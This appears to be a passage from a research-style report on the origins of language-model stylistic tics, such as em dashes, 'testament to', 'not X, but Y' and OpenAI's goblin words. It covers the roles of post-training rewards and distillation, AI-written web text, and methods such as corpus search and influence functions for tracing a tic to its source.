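The source of "serendipity" is less clear. The Olmo 3.1 32B base model never picked it in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the top choice, at 14 per cent, and the later stages reduced it to 7 and then 2 per cent. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of these, a language model had written the output of a fictional random-word tool, and "serendipity" was the most common result, appearing 21 times. Parikh presents this as a correlation. Training the same base model with and without those examples would show whether they were responsible.

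In a controlled experiment reported in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they later tested. The tuned model still had favourite metaphors for most topics, such as time as a river. They then added one new metaphor per topic to the training set. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, that image's share rose to between 48 and 92 per cent. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share reached only 1 to 12 per cent. Adding a food metaphor such as "time is a sandwich" had no effect, and 48 per cent of the metaphors for time still involved a river.

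The base model also had favourites, though not always the same ones. When its prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's answer might, 87 per cent of its metaphors for time used a river. Its most common metaphor for language was a bridge, while a fine-tuned version most often used a map. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT reveals and amplifies existing favourites but doesn't introduce new ones.

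The paper's own results show that SFT can teach a model an unfamiliar habit, so the claim that it cannot is too strong. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough in a set of about a thousand examples, and commercial SFT data can repeat a phrase thousands of times. The experiment does show that an unfamiliar habit needs more examples than a familiar one, which fits the idea of a prior.

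The largest effect may not always come at SFT. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared longer answers from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families. The average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The later stages have more room to change long answers than one-word answers, because long answers have a structure and a tone that raters can favour. SFT also doesn't always narrow a model's range. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it can leave answers either more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

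### A construction that automatic judges favour

Models also overuse the sentence pattern "not X, but Y". *Artificial Epanorthosis* attributes this chiefly to human feedback, with motivational posts and advertising copy on the web as another likely source. The paper describes this as an extrapolation from research on words, since it didn't compare base models with tuned ones.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence for the Mandarin form of the construction. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as the human sample did. Peng and colleagues then classified 307 of the models' uses, and only 33 human ones, by whether the context called for a correction. For example, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful if the user has just upgraded the CPU without success, but not if nobody has mentioned the CPU. They labelled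 52.8 per cent of the models' uses as correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3 per cent of the human ones.

To find out whether training rewards the construction, they rewrote the answers as "Y, not X" and scored both versions with five reward models. Even where the correction was unnecessary, three models gave the original wording a higher score in 68 to 77 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. The bias remained when a separate model had rated the two versions equal in general quality. Of the other two reward models, one had a weaker bias towards the original and the other tended to score the rewritten version higher.

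Language models acting as judges showed a similar preference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred answers with an uncalled-for "not X but Y" correction to answers that simply stated Y, with an average score of 0.63, where 0.5 means no preference. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.52. Neither judge scored the construction higher when the context called for it. A model trained on such judgments would learn to use the construction more often without learning when it is useful.

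In open models, both SFT and preference training tended to raise the construction's frequency. This evidence is better than Juzek and Ward's for "underscore", because Peng and colleagues measured the stages separately and showed a matching bias in the evaluators. It doesn't prove that those evaluators caused the tic in the five commercial models, whose developers may use different evaluators.

### OpenAI's goblins

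The most complete account of how a tic arose in a commercial model comes from OpenAI, which investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

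That didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common. This time the investigators found that they clustered among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT offered. Its instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, the word therefore appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in other responses.

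The instructions alone could have explained this clustering, because playful prose may naturally mention goblins more often. The investigators therefore examined the training, using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. Answers that mentioned these creatures looked suitably playful, although nobody had intended to reward the words themselves.

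The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, although only the Nerdy answers earned the reward. This can happen because a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. The formula for preference training doesn't predict the spread, because it treats every prompt separately. According to the formula, the odds of mentioning goblins should stay the same where the reward doesn't depend on them.

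OpenAI describes a loop that could have strengthened the effect. Reinforcement learning produced answers that mentioned goblins more often, and some of the model's answers then became SFT examples, which taught the next model to treat the word as normal. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that the models overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" in the same way, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

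OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the creature words.

This is strong evidence that the reward contributed, since it links the tic to a specific training signal and shows the rate rising during training. OpenAI hasn't published the rates or retrained a model without the reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase the reward caused. The drop in goblin mentions after Nerdy's retirement is weak evidence of the reward's effect, because removing the source of two thirds of the mentions would have lowered the total whatever had caused them.

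The corpus played a minor part. It taught the model what goblins are and that people use them in jokes, which gave the reward a usage to amplify. At β = 0.1, a rare word can become 175 per cent more frequent if the preference for it is just strong enough that a rater would choose it 52.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's settings are unknown, but a tic of that size doesn't require a corpus full of goblins or a reward that strongly favours them.

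### Altman's remarks on the em dash

The only direct statement about post-training and the em dash comes from Sam Altman. DEV Community quotes him telling the podcast host Theo Von that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes". 99% Invisible reports that he then added, "Now I think we have too many."

Altman was in a position to know, and his account fits the tenfold increase between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o better than the old-books explanation does. But he doesn't say how OpenAI added the dashes. The company could have written them into example answers, rewarded them on purpose, or trained on ratings from users who happened to prefer answers with dashes. In the last case, nobody would have decided to add them, and "we added" would be a loose description. Goedecke thinks raters may have found dashes more conversational, but doesn't know what evidence could confirm or refute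 this.

Researchers could use Peng and colleagues' method to test whether reward models score answers with dashes higher. They would take answers that contain dashes, replace each dash with a comma or a colon, and score both versions with public reward models. If the versions with dashes consistently scored higher, that would show that common training signals reward the dash, though not that OpenAI's did. Human raters could judge the same pairs, but many of them now associate the dash with ChatGPT, as they do "delve", which could affect their judgments.

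ChatGPT began to follow requests to avoid em dashes in November 2025, but Gizmodo points out that this didn't change how often it used them by default. When OpenAI had ChatGPT write an apology for ruining the em dash, the apology contained an em dash. A company can train a model to follow instructions about style without moderating its default style.

### How far post-training selects from the corpus

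These results support the view that post-training mostly selects from habits a model already has, since the formula can only multiply existing probabilities. Base models usually already rank the favourite answer first, and some favourites, such as a river as an image for time, are natural choices.

In practice, this restriction does little to limit how common a feature can become. At β = 0.1, training can raise a phrase from one answer in a million to one in ten if raters choose answers with the phrase about 76 per cent of the time, a clear but not extreme preference. Almost any English expression occurs somewhere in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so the corpus rules out very few tics.

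A phrase's ordinary frequency matters more when a model learns from its own answers, because reinforcement learning can only reward phrases that the model produces during training. Olmo 3 uses about 100,000 prompts in this stage. With one attempt per prompt, a phrase that occurs once in a thousand answers would appear about a hundred times, while a phrase that occurs once in a million would probably appear only if the model tried each prompt many times. The corpus therefore gives fairly common expressions an advantage. SFT can teach phrases that the model would almost never produce itself, because its examples can come from another writer, as the repeated sandwich metaphors show.

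A corpus can make more than one style possible, with later training determining which one readers see. According to Parikh, DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same pretrained model, yet their most frequent answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Freeburg's two Llama models also shared a corpus, but only the base version wrote any dashes. Talkie produced lists after modern feedback even though its corpus ended in 1930.

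Pretraining probably has the most influence where post-training doesn't strongly favor any option. No company is likely to reward "oak" over other trees, so a base model's leaning toward it survives and grows. "Goblin" is at the other extreme, because a specific reward made an uncommon word more frequent. "Underscore" and "not X, but Y" appear closer to "goblin", since both became more common after pretraining. The same is probably true of the em dash, but the evidence for that is Altman's statement and how sharply the rate changes from one model to the next.

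## Tics passed on through text written by other models

Language models now write many of the example answers in post-training data and a growing share of the text on the web. A model can therefore pick up a tic from an earlier model, which makes the tic's original source much harder to find.

### Two routes from model to model

In distillation, developers deliberately train a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher". Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* that the developers of OLMo 2 fine-tuned it on answers from GPT-4o. The changes that other researchers measured at OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning stage may therefore partly reflect GPT-4o's style. OpenAI and Anthropic now forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, which gives developers who do so a reason not to disclose it.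 Both companies have reported attempts to collect answers for this purpose.

Even when a developer names the teacher model, readers usually can't trace a tic any further back, because the teacher's own corpus is secret. If a teacher learned to use dashes from old novels and a student model learned from the teacher's essays, the student would have the habit even if its own corpus contained no novels.

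The second route is accidental. People publish text that a chatbot wrote or edited, and the next web crawl collects it. Developers label synthetic data in their records, but these pages look like any others on the web. They often give a date and an author's name, but rarely the name of a model.

### What students inherit

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on another model's answers passes on its style. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. This reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' answers apart from 96.5 per cent to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They also fine-tuned two copies of a third base model, Qwen2.5 7B, each on answers from a different model. A classifier told these copies' answers apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

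The second result shows that the students differed, but it doesn't directly show that each resembled its own teacher, because the classifier learned from the students' answers. The first pair might also have become alike if one human had written all the dialogues. Still, a modest amount of fine-tuning text influenced style more than the differences between two companies' pretraining did. Much of that style is word choice. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation from five commercial models' answers and shuffled the words, a classifier still identified the right model 88.9 per cent of the time.

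Sentence patterns also pass from teacher models to their students. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2 on the output of five larger models and tried to identify each copy's teacher. The overall similarity of the texts barely helped. A classifier based on common sequences of four parts of speech identified the right teacher 51 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the task, and one based on short word sequences did so 44 to 68 per cent of the time. Both results are well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, but far from reliable.

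An inherited style can also survive later training. Jang and colleagues examined twelve public models that various groups had developed from two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Ten of the twelve were trained further without any more of those answers. The researchers compared each model's part-of-speech sequences with those of several possible teachers, adjusting for similarities among the teachers. Their method picked R1 as the teacher of all twelve, but not of either original model that had later been trained on R1's answers.

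Conspicuous phrases are easier to remove than subtle ones. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 of 200 maths answers, and Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200. A developer can keep such markers out of the training answers by giving the teacher model a detailed template, so a student model that lacks them may still have been trained on that teacher's answers.

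Resemblance between two models also doesn't show which one copied the other. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell five models' answers apart, then used it to classify a sixth model's answers. It attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, which might suggest that Grok learned from ChatGPT. But it also attributed 55.9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model released seven months after the version of ChatGPT they tested. The classifier had to choose one of the five, even if none was a close match.

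Some differences between models may not come from any particular text. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that researchers could still tell apart models trained from scratch under closely matched conditions, and that the order of the training data had a relatively strong effect.

### "A testament to"

The phrase "a testament to" is a good candidate for a tic that spread between models. For *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) built a corpus of model-written English to match BE21, a collection of 500 samples of British English from around 2021. As in their benchmark of stylistic variation, they had models continue the opening of each sample, and the 13 models produced about 27 million tokens.

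| Phrase | Models, uses per million | Humans, uses per million |
|---|---|---|
| testament to | 222 | 7 |
| a testament to the | 163 | 0 |

The models used "testament to" about 32 times as often as the human writers. BE21 has only about a million words, so the human rate is based on roughly seven uses, and the true ratio could plausibly be between 15 and 65. The models' rate may also be higher than in everyday use, because 14 of the 32 sets of texts came from models running at a temperature of 0, which favours stock phrases.

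"Testament to" is common in instruction-tuned models from several companies but rare or absent in base models. The corpus includes two base models, OpenAI's davinci-002 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which together wrote just under a million words. At the human rate, they would have used the phrase about seven times, so its rarity suggests that pretraining gave them roughly the human rate or less. The comparison is imperfect because the base models only continued the passage, while most of the tuned models were instructed to write at least 5,000 words, which could have encouraged padding.

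### Distillation or shared taste?

Milička and colleagues call distillation "a plausible explanation". Companies often fine-tune their models on other models' answers, so a tic in one model's answers can spread to other models. The experiments with student and teacher models show that this can happen.

But the pattern would look the same if each company's raters had independently favoured the phrase. Ratings, like distillation, influence a model after pretraining, and raters at different companies may share tastes. They might even be the same people, if companies hire through the same contractors. Peng and colleagues found a bias towards "not X, but Y" in most of their reward models, which supports this possibility. No one seems to have tested reward models for a bias towards "testament to".

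Distillation can't explain how the habit began, because some model had to acquire it first. Wikipedia's editors associate "testament" with GPT-4, whose knowledge cutoff is September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so its pretraining corpus can't have contained much chatbot prose. Its post-training data came later and could have included answers from earlier OpenAI models, but that wouldn't explain how those models acquired the habit. Most likely, post-training created the habit in one or more early models and distillation helped spread it.

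Human raters are also a weaker explanation for Claude's tics, because Anthropic trained it partly on feedback from a model that followed written principles. A model that rates answers can pass on its stylistic preferences without writing any of the training text. Claude probably influenced Talkie's use of lists this way.

OLMo 2 could help distinguish between the explanations, because its developers have released versions from each stage of training. If "testament to" became common after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers, that would support distillation as the explanation. If it became common only after preference training, shared taste would be more likely.

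### Em dashes in medical preprints

Published writing has changed since chatbots became available, and some of the best evidence comes from medRxiv, where health researchers post papers before peer review. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* examined the discussion sections of 69,632 preprints posted between 2020 and 2025. The author registered the analysis plan in advance, including tests that could have contradicted the main result.

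| Year | Preprints | Discussions with an em dash |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12,061 | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 11,367 | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 9,681 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 10,281 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 12,097 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 14,145 | 20.3% |

The share of discussions with at least one em dash rose from 4.23 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 11.58 per cent after, and the number of em dashes for a given length of text more than tripled.

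The additional tests make it less likely that a general change in fashion or formatting explains the rise in dashes. Among preprints from before ChatGPT, dashes were not meaningfully more common after June 2021 than before it. In acknowledgements, which authors have less reason to polish with a chatbot, the share with a dash rose only from 0.22 to 0.46 per cent. Eight words associated with AI, including "delve" and "underscore", also became more common in the abstracts. However, other punctuation marks became slightly more common too, so the study had no stable mark to compare with the dash.

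The study attributes the delay until 2024 to researchers' gradual adoption of chatbots and to better models. The models' punctuation probably also contributed. Researchers would have had few dashes to copy from GPT-3.5, but many more from GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. If this is right, the share should fall as researchers switch to the newest models, which rarely use dashes.

A dash is weak evidence that an individual paper was written with AI help. In 2025, 32.1 per cent of preprints that disclosed AI help had a dash in the discussion section, compared with 19.9 per cent of those without a disclosure. A dash therefore raises the odds that a paper contains a disclosure by a factor of only 1.6. Undisclosed AI use narrows the gap between the two groups, but about two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI help had no dash in that section. The study also doesn't establish that AI caused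 the overall rise.

Where researchers get their text also affects what they find. The author first tried PubMed, the largest database of medical papers, and found no em dashes because PubMed standardises punctuation. If all the medical abstracts in a model's training data came from PubMed, they would contain almost no em dashes, however many the authors had typed.

Vocabulary changed in a similar way in the language-technology papers that Miletić and Falk studied. Plain words such as "use", "good" and "then" became less common, while "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common. But *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words associated with AI became less frequent after 2022 in news written in eight languages, though changes in which outlets the collections covered may explain some of these declines.

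### How much of the web AI writes

Three recent studies estimate how much of the web contains AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Pew study that also measured dashes on the web, used almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English pages from the Internet Archive.

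| Study | Pages | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published | Mid-2025 | About 35% |

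New pages naturally contain more AI text than the web as a whole, but the gap between 10 and 33 per cent for English pages needs another explanation. Both studies used the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues used a second detector as well and corrected for errors. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

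where f is the share of human pages that the detector flags by mistake and d is the share of AI pages it catches. Pew's detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72 per cent of AI pages, roughly its score on one English benchmark, the corrected share would be 13 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the threshold for calling a page AI-written. Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, so it was evidently less strict and would catch more lightly edited text.

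Filtering can leave a developer's corpus with a larger or smaller share of AI text than the crawl it came from. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least-connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most central ones. A filter that favours well-known sites would therefore lower the share of AI text, while one that favours pages resembling chatbot answers, as Olmo 3's may, could raise it.

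AI text on the web could make a tic stronger with each generation of models. Suppose post-training multiplies a phrase's rate in the corpus by k, and a share s of the corpus comes from the previous generation of models. If the human rate is 1 and rₙ is the rate in generation n, the next generation's rate is

rₙ₊₁ = k × [(1 − s) + s × rₙ]

With k = 2 and s = 0.24, a first model trained only on human text uses the phrase at twice the human rate. The next model uses it at 2.5 times the human rate, and later ones approach 2.9 times. With k = 5, the first three models use it at 5, 9.8 and 15.6 times the human rate, and under the formula the rate rises without limit because k × s is more than 1. Developers can break the cycle by changing k. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely uses dashes, although Bestvater and colleagues found that dashes on newly published pages had roughly doubled since early 2023.

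Dolezal and colleagues looked for a broader loss of variety in writing style and found no statistically significant change as AI text became more common. They compared overall summaries of style, so they could easily have missed a large increase in a few phrases.

### Why the date of a text matters

A researcher who finds a model's tic in a recent corpus may be seeing the tic's effect on the web rather than its cause. Suppose people use "testament to" 7 times per million words on every kind of website, and AI-written pages contain it 222 times per million, as in Milička and colleagues' corpus. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5 per cent of .com pages and 5.8 per cent of .gov pages contain AI text. If AI wrote all the text on those pages, the phrase would appear about 70 times per million words on .com sites and 20 on .gov sites. It would look like a habit of commercial writing that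 models had picked up, even though people used it equally often on both kinds of site.

Archived copies from before ChatGPT avoid most of this problem. Visokay and colleagues treat crawls from before 2022 as almost free of AI text, since earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote little of the web. The date of the archived copy is more reliable than the date printed on the page, because a site's owner can rewrite an old article without changing its date. A new crawl also contains many old pages, which a researcher can use after matching them to early copies.

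For models trained after 2022, however, leaving out recent pages could remove the real source of a tic. A web page from 2024 may contain one of GPT-4o's tics because GPT-4o wrote the text, and a model trained in 2026 may then learn the tic from that page.

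## Tracing a feature to its source: corpus search, influence estimates and retraining

Researchers can look for the source of a tic by searching the training data for it, estimating how much each training text contributed to it, or training models with and without a suspected source. Searching takes the least compute and retraining the most, but only retraining directly tests whether a source causes the tic.

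### How to search trillions of tokens

Scanning several trillion tokens for every query would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

| Place in the list | Text from that position onwards | Position in the string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
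| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

Entries that begin the same way are next to each other. To count the letter "a", the software only has to find the first and last entries that start with it. These are in places 1 and 4, so the letter occurs four times. The software finds each entry by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. In a list of a trillion positions, each search takes about 40 steps.

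Each token takes seven bytes, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the list, so an index of 1.4 trillion tokens fills about 10 terabytes. Liu and colleagues built one that size in two days, and it can count a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. Larger corpora need more hardware. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours and 52 terabytes to index Olmo 3's pretraining data.

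The searches count only exact matches, so their totals are too low for many purposes. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a curly quotation mark or a different line break changes a sentence's tokens, so the search misses it. A failed query also looks like a true zero, so researchers should check that the index is working before they conclude that a phrase is absent. *Who Put the I in AI?* reduces the undercount by searching for each phrase with and without an initial capital and with both kinds of apostrophe. A count of dashes would likewise have to include every form of the mark.

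### From an answer to matching documents

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index to find training documents that share wording with a model's answer. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes all the training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, this data amounts to 3.2 billion documents.

For each token in the answer, the software searches the sorted list for the text from that token to the end of the answer. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, but the search finds where it would belong, and one of the two entries next to that position must share the longest opening with it. One search per token therefore finds the longest match from every starting point. The software discards matches that lie inside longer ones, continue past a full stop or line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.

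Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It measures rarity by multiplying the frequencies of a match's tokens, so a lower score means a rarer match. A match of three tokens that each make up 1 per cent of the corpus scores one in a million. A match of two tokens, with frequencies of one in 100 and one in a million, scores one in 100 million. A short match with an unusual word can therefore rank as rarer than a longer one made of common words.

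OLMoTrace then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

In one case study, on expressions that seem creative, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The phrase was therefore not new, but the match doesn't show that the model learned it from that story. If a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, OLMoTrace shows a random ten.

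### Why a match isn't a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the retrieved documents caused the answer. One reason is that matches are very common. When Barmina and colleagues gave three open models ordinary sentences to continue, the longest match between a continuation and the corpus averaged 13 to 18 tokens. Almost any tic is shorter than that, so we should expect to find it in the corpus.

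The size of each training stage also affects where the matches come from. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo 2 model's English answers to moral questions. Pretraining supplied 96.4 per cent of the retrieved documents and post-training 2.8 per cent. Post-training examples make up only about 0.05 per cent of the model's training documents, so they appeared in the results roughly 50 times as often as their number would predict, though neither this ratio nor the raw shares measure influence.

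Rare phrases seem to offer better evidence. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes how Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for expressions that appear in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in infini-gram's web collection. Chakrabarty argues that one can say "with some confidence" that such an expression came from books. These expressions covered 41.6 per cent of the text in bestselling self-published books with substantial amounts of detected AI text.

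The comparison groups weaken this argument. In similar bestsellers with no detected AI text, the expressions covered 37.2 per cent of the wording, and those writers probably didn't take that much from a few obscure volumes. The figure for award-winning or nominated literature was 19.1 per cent. Genre therefore seems to matter much more than whether a model wrote the book, and romance and thriller writers probably come up with many of the same phrases independently.

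If 5,000 pages contain the same sentence, a search can't show which copies affected the model, or whether any single copy mattered. Approximate matching finds more possible sources, but each is less certain. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) limited their search to exact copies and copies with renamed variables, because more loosely similar code could be a generalisation from many sources, with no single original.

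Some tics can't be found by searching for a string. A model may follow every long sentence with a short one, or end each paragraph on a maxim, using different words each time. To find such habits in a corpus, researchers first have to measure its sentence lengths or analyse its grammar. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) released 10 billion tokens of English with the grammatical structure of every sentence marked. That is less than 0.2 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining text, but enough to estimate how common a pattern is in each kind of source.

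Researchers can't search the training corpora of most commercial models, so they use a substitute. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) built one from 14 sources, including scientific papers, Reddit, self-published fiction and web pages, totaling about 600 billion tokens. Wherever possible, it left out anything written after December 2022, which excludes most chatbot text. Such a substitute can show how common a phrase was in human writing, but not how much of that writing a company trained on or how often the company repeated it in training.

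### What influence functions estimate

Training data attribution tries to go beyond matching text by estimating how much particular training documents contributed to a model's behaviour. Many methods build on influence functions, which estimate how much worse a model would predict some text if it had been trained without one document. Calculating this exactly would require retraining the model once for every document.

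Influence functions use only the finished model. Let L(q) be the model's penalty, or loss, on the text of interest, and L(z) its loss on a training document. The gradient ∇L shows how steeply a loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how quickly those slopes themselves change. If the corpus has N documents, removing z should raise the loss on q by about

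(1/N) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

At the end of training, the gradients of the loss on the training documents sum to zero. Removing a document z and training to convergence again would shift the parameters by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/N, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss and N is the number of documents. The dot product of this shift with ∇L(q) estimates how much the loss on a passage q would change. A positive result means that z helped the model predict q.

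The formula is easiest to check on a model with a single parameter. Suppose a certain kind of phrase occurs 1,000 times in the training data and a dash follows it 30 times. The parameter is the log-odds of a dash, and training sets it to give a probability of 3 per cent. The gradient is −0.97 for an example with a dash and 0.03 for one without, and H is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291. Removing one example with a dash should therefore raise the loss on a dash by 0.97² / 0.0291 / 1,000, or 0.0323. Actual retraining would leave 29 dashes in 999 examples and raise the loss by 0.0329, so the estimate is within 2 per cent of the true value.

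Influence estimates are much less accurate for large changes. Adding up the estimates for all 30 examples with dashes gives an increase in loss of 0.97, but a model retrained without any of them would give the dash a probability of 0, which makes the loss infinite. When the proposed explanation is an entire source, such as old books, the scores for single documents may not add up to the effect of the whole source.

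### Approximations and broken assumptions

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so even for a small model with 67 million parameters, it would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that avoid computing the full Hessian. GradSim ignores curvature and scores a document by how closely its gradient resembles that of the text of interest. TrackStar estimates curvature from how compressed gradients vary together. K-FAC splits the Hessian by layer and approximates each part with much smaller matrices.

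The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. The standard remedies make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret their scores as how strongly a trained model responds when a sentence receives more weight, not as direct predictions of the effect of retraining without that sentence.

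Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, because they started from different random parameters or processed the documents in a different order. Suppose 1 per cent of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents contain a certain phrase. Removing one of those 97 million documents would change the model far less than these random differences do, so no experiment could confirm that document's influence score.

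### What retraining has shown about influence scores

Two studies from late 2026 used retraining to test influence functions on grammar, which is closer to style than the facts that earlier research mostly examined.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences containing a particular construction. They selected test sentences that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked whether the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the construction. With the best method, up to 86 per cent did for phrases such as "there are few cars". The share was 30 per cent for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself" and at most 35 per cent for facts.

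BM25, which only compares words, found sentences with reflexives 100 per cent of the time in a test where a single word, such as "himself" or "herself", separated the right sentence from the wrong one. Word matching will probably also work well for tics such as "delve", and more complicated methods are worth trying mainly for patterns without fixed wording.

Many of the influential sentences without the construction were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues tested such indirect evidence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon, according to their filters, and retrained the model. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They started every retrained model from the same parameters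 as its original and trained it on the remaining sentences in the same order.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy by 3 to 44 percentage points more than removing the random ones, with a median of about 12. The difference appeared for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of those lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences did. This is strong evidence that influence scores can find text that affects accuracy, at least in models with 67 million parameters trained on Wikipedia.

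If style works like grammar, counting a feature in the corpus may miss some of its sources. A model might learn when to interrupt a sentence partly from asides in brackets or between commas, and then use dashes for the same purpose. The weighted average of sources misses this because it counts only dashes.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing training examples or giving them more weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a more general test, in which researchers retrain models on many random subsets of the data and measure how well the scores predict the models' outputs. No one seems to have used this test to check whether the scores predict how often a stylistic feature appears.

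### Has anyone traced style this way?

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) come closest to tracing a stylistic feature to its source in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a small model on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books and had it continue sentences by various authors. For each continuation, they made two slightly adjusted versions of the model, one more likely to produce it and one less likely. They then ranked the training passages by how much the loss on them differed between the two versions.

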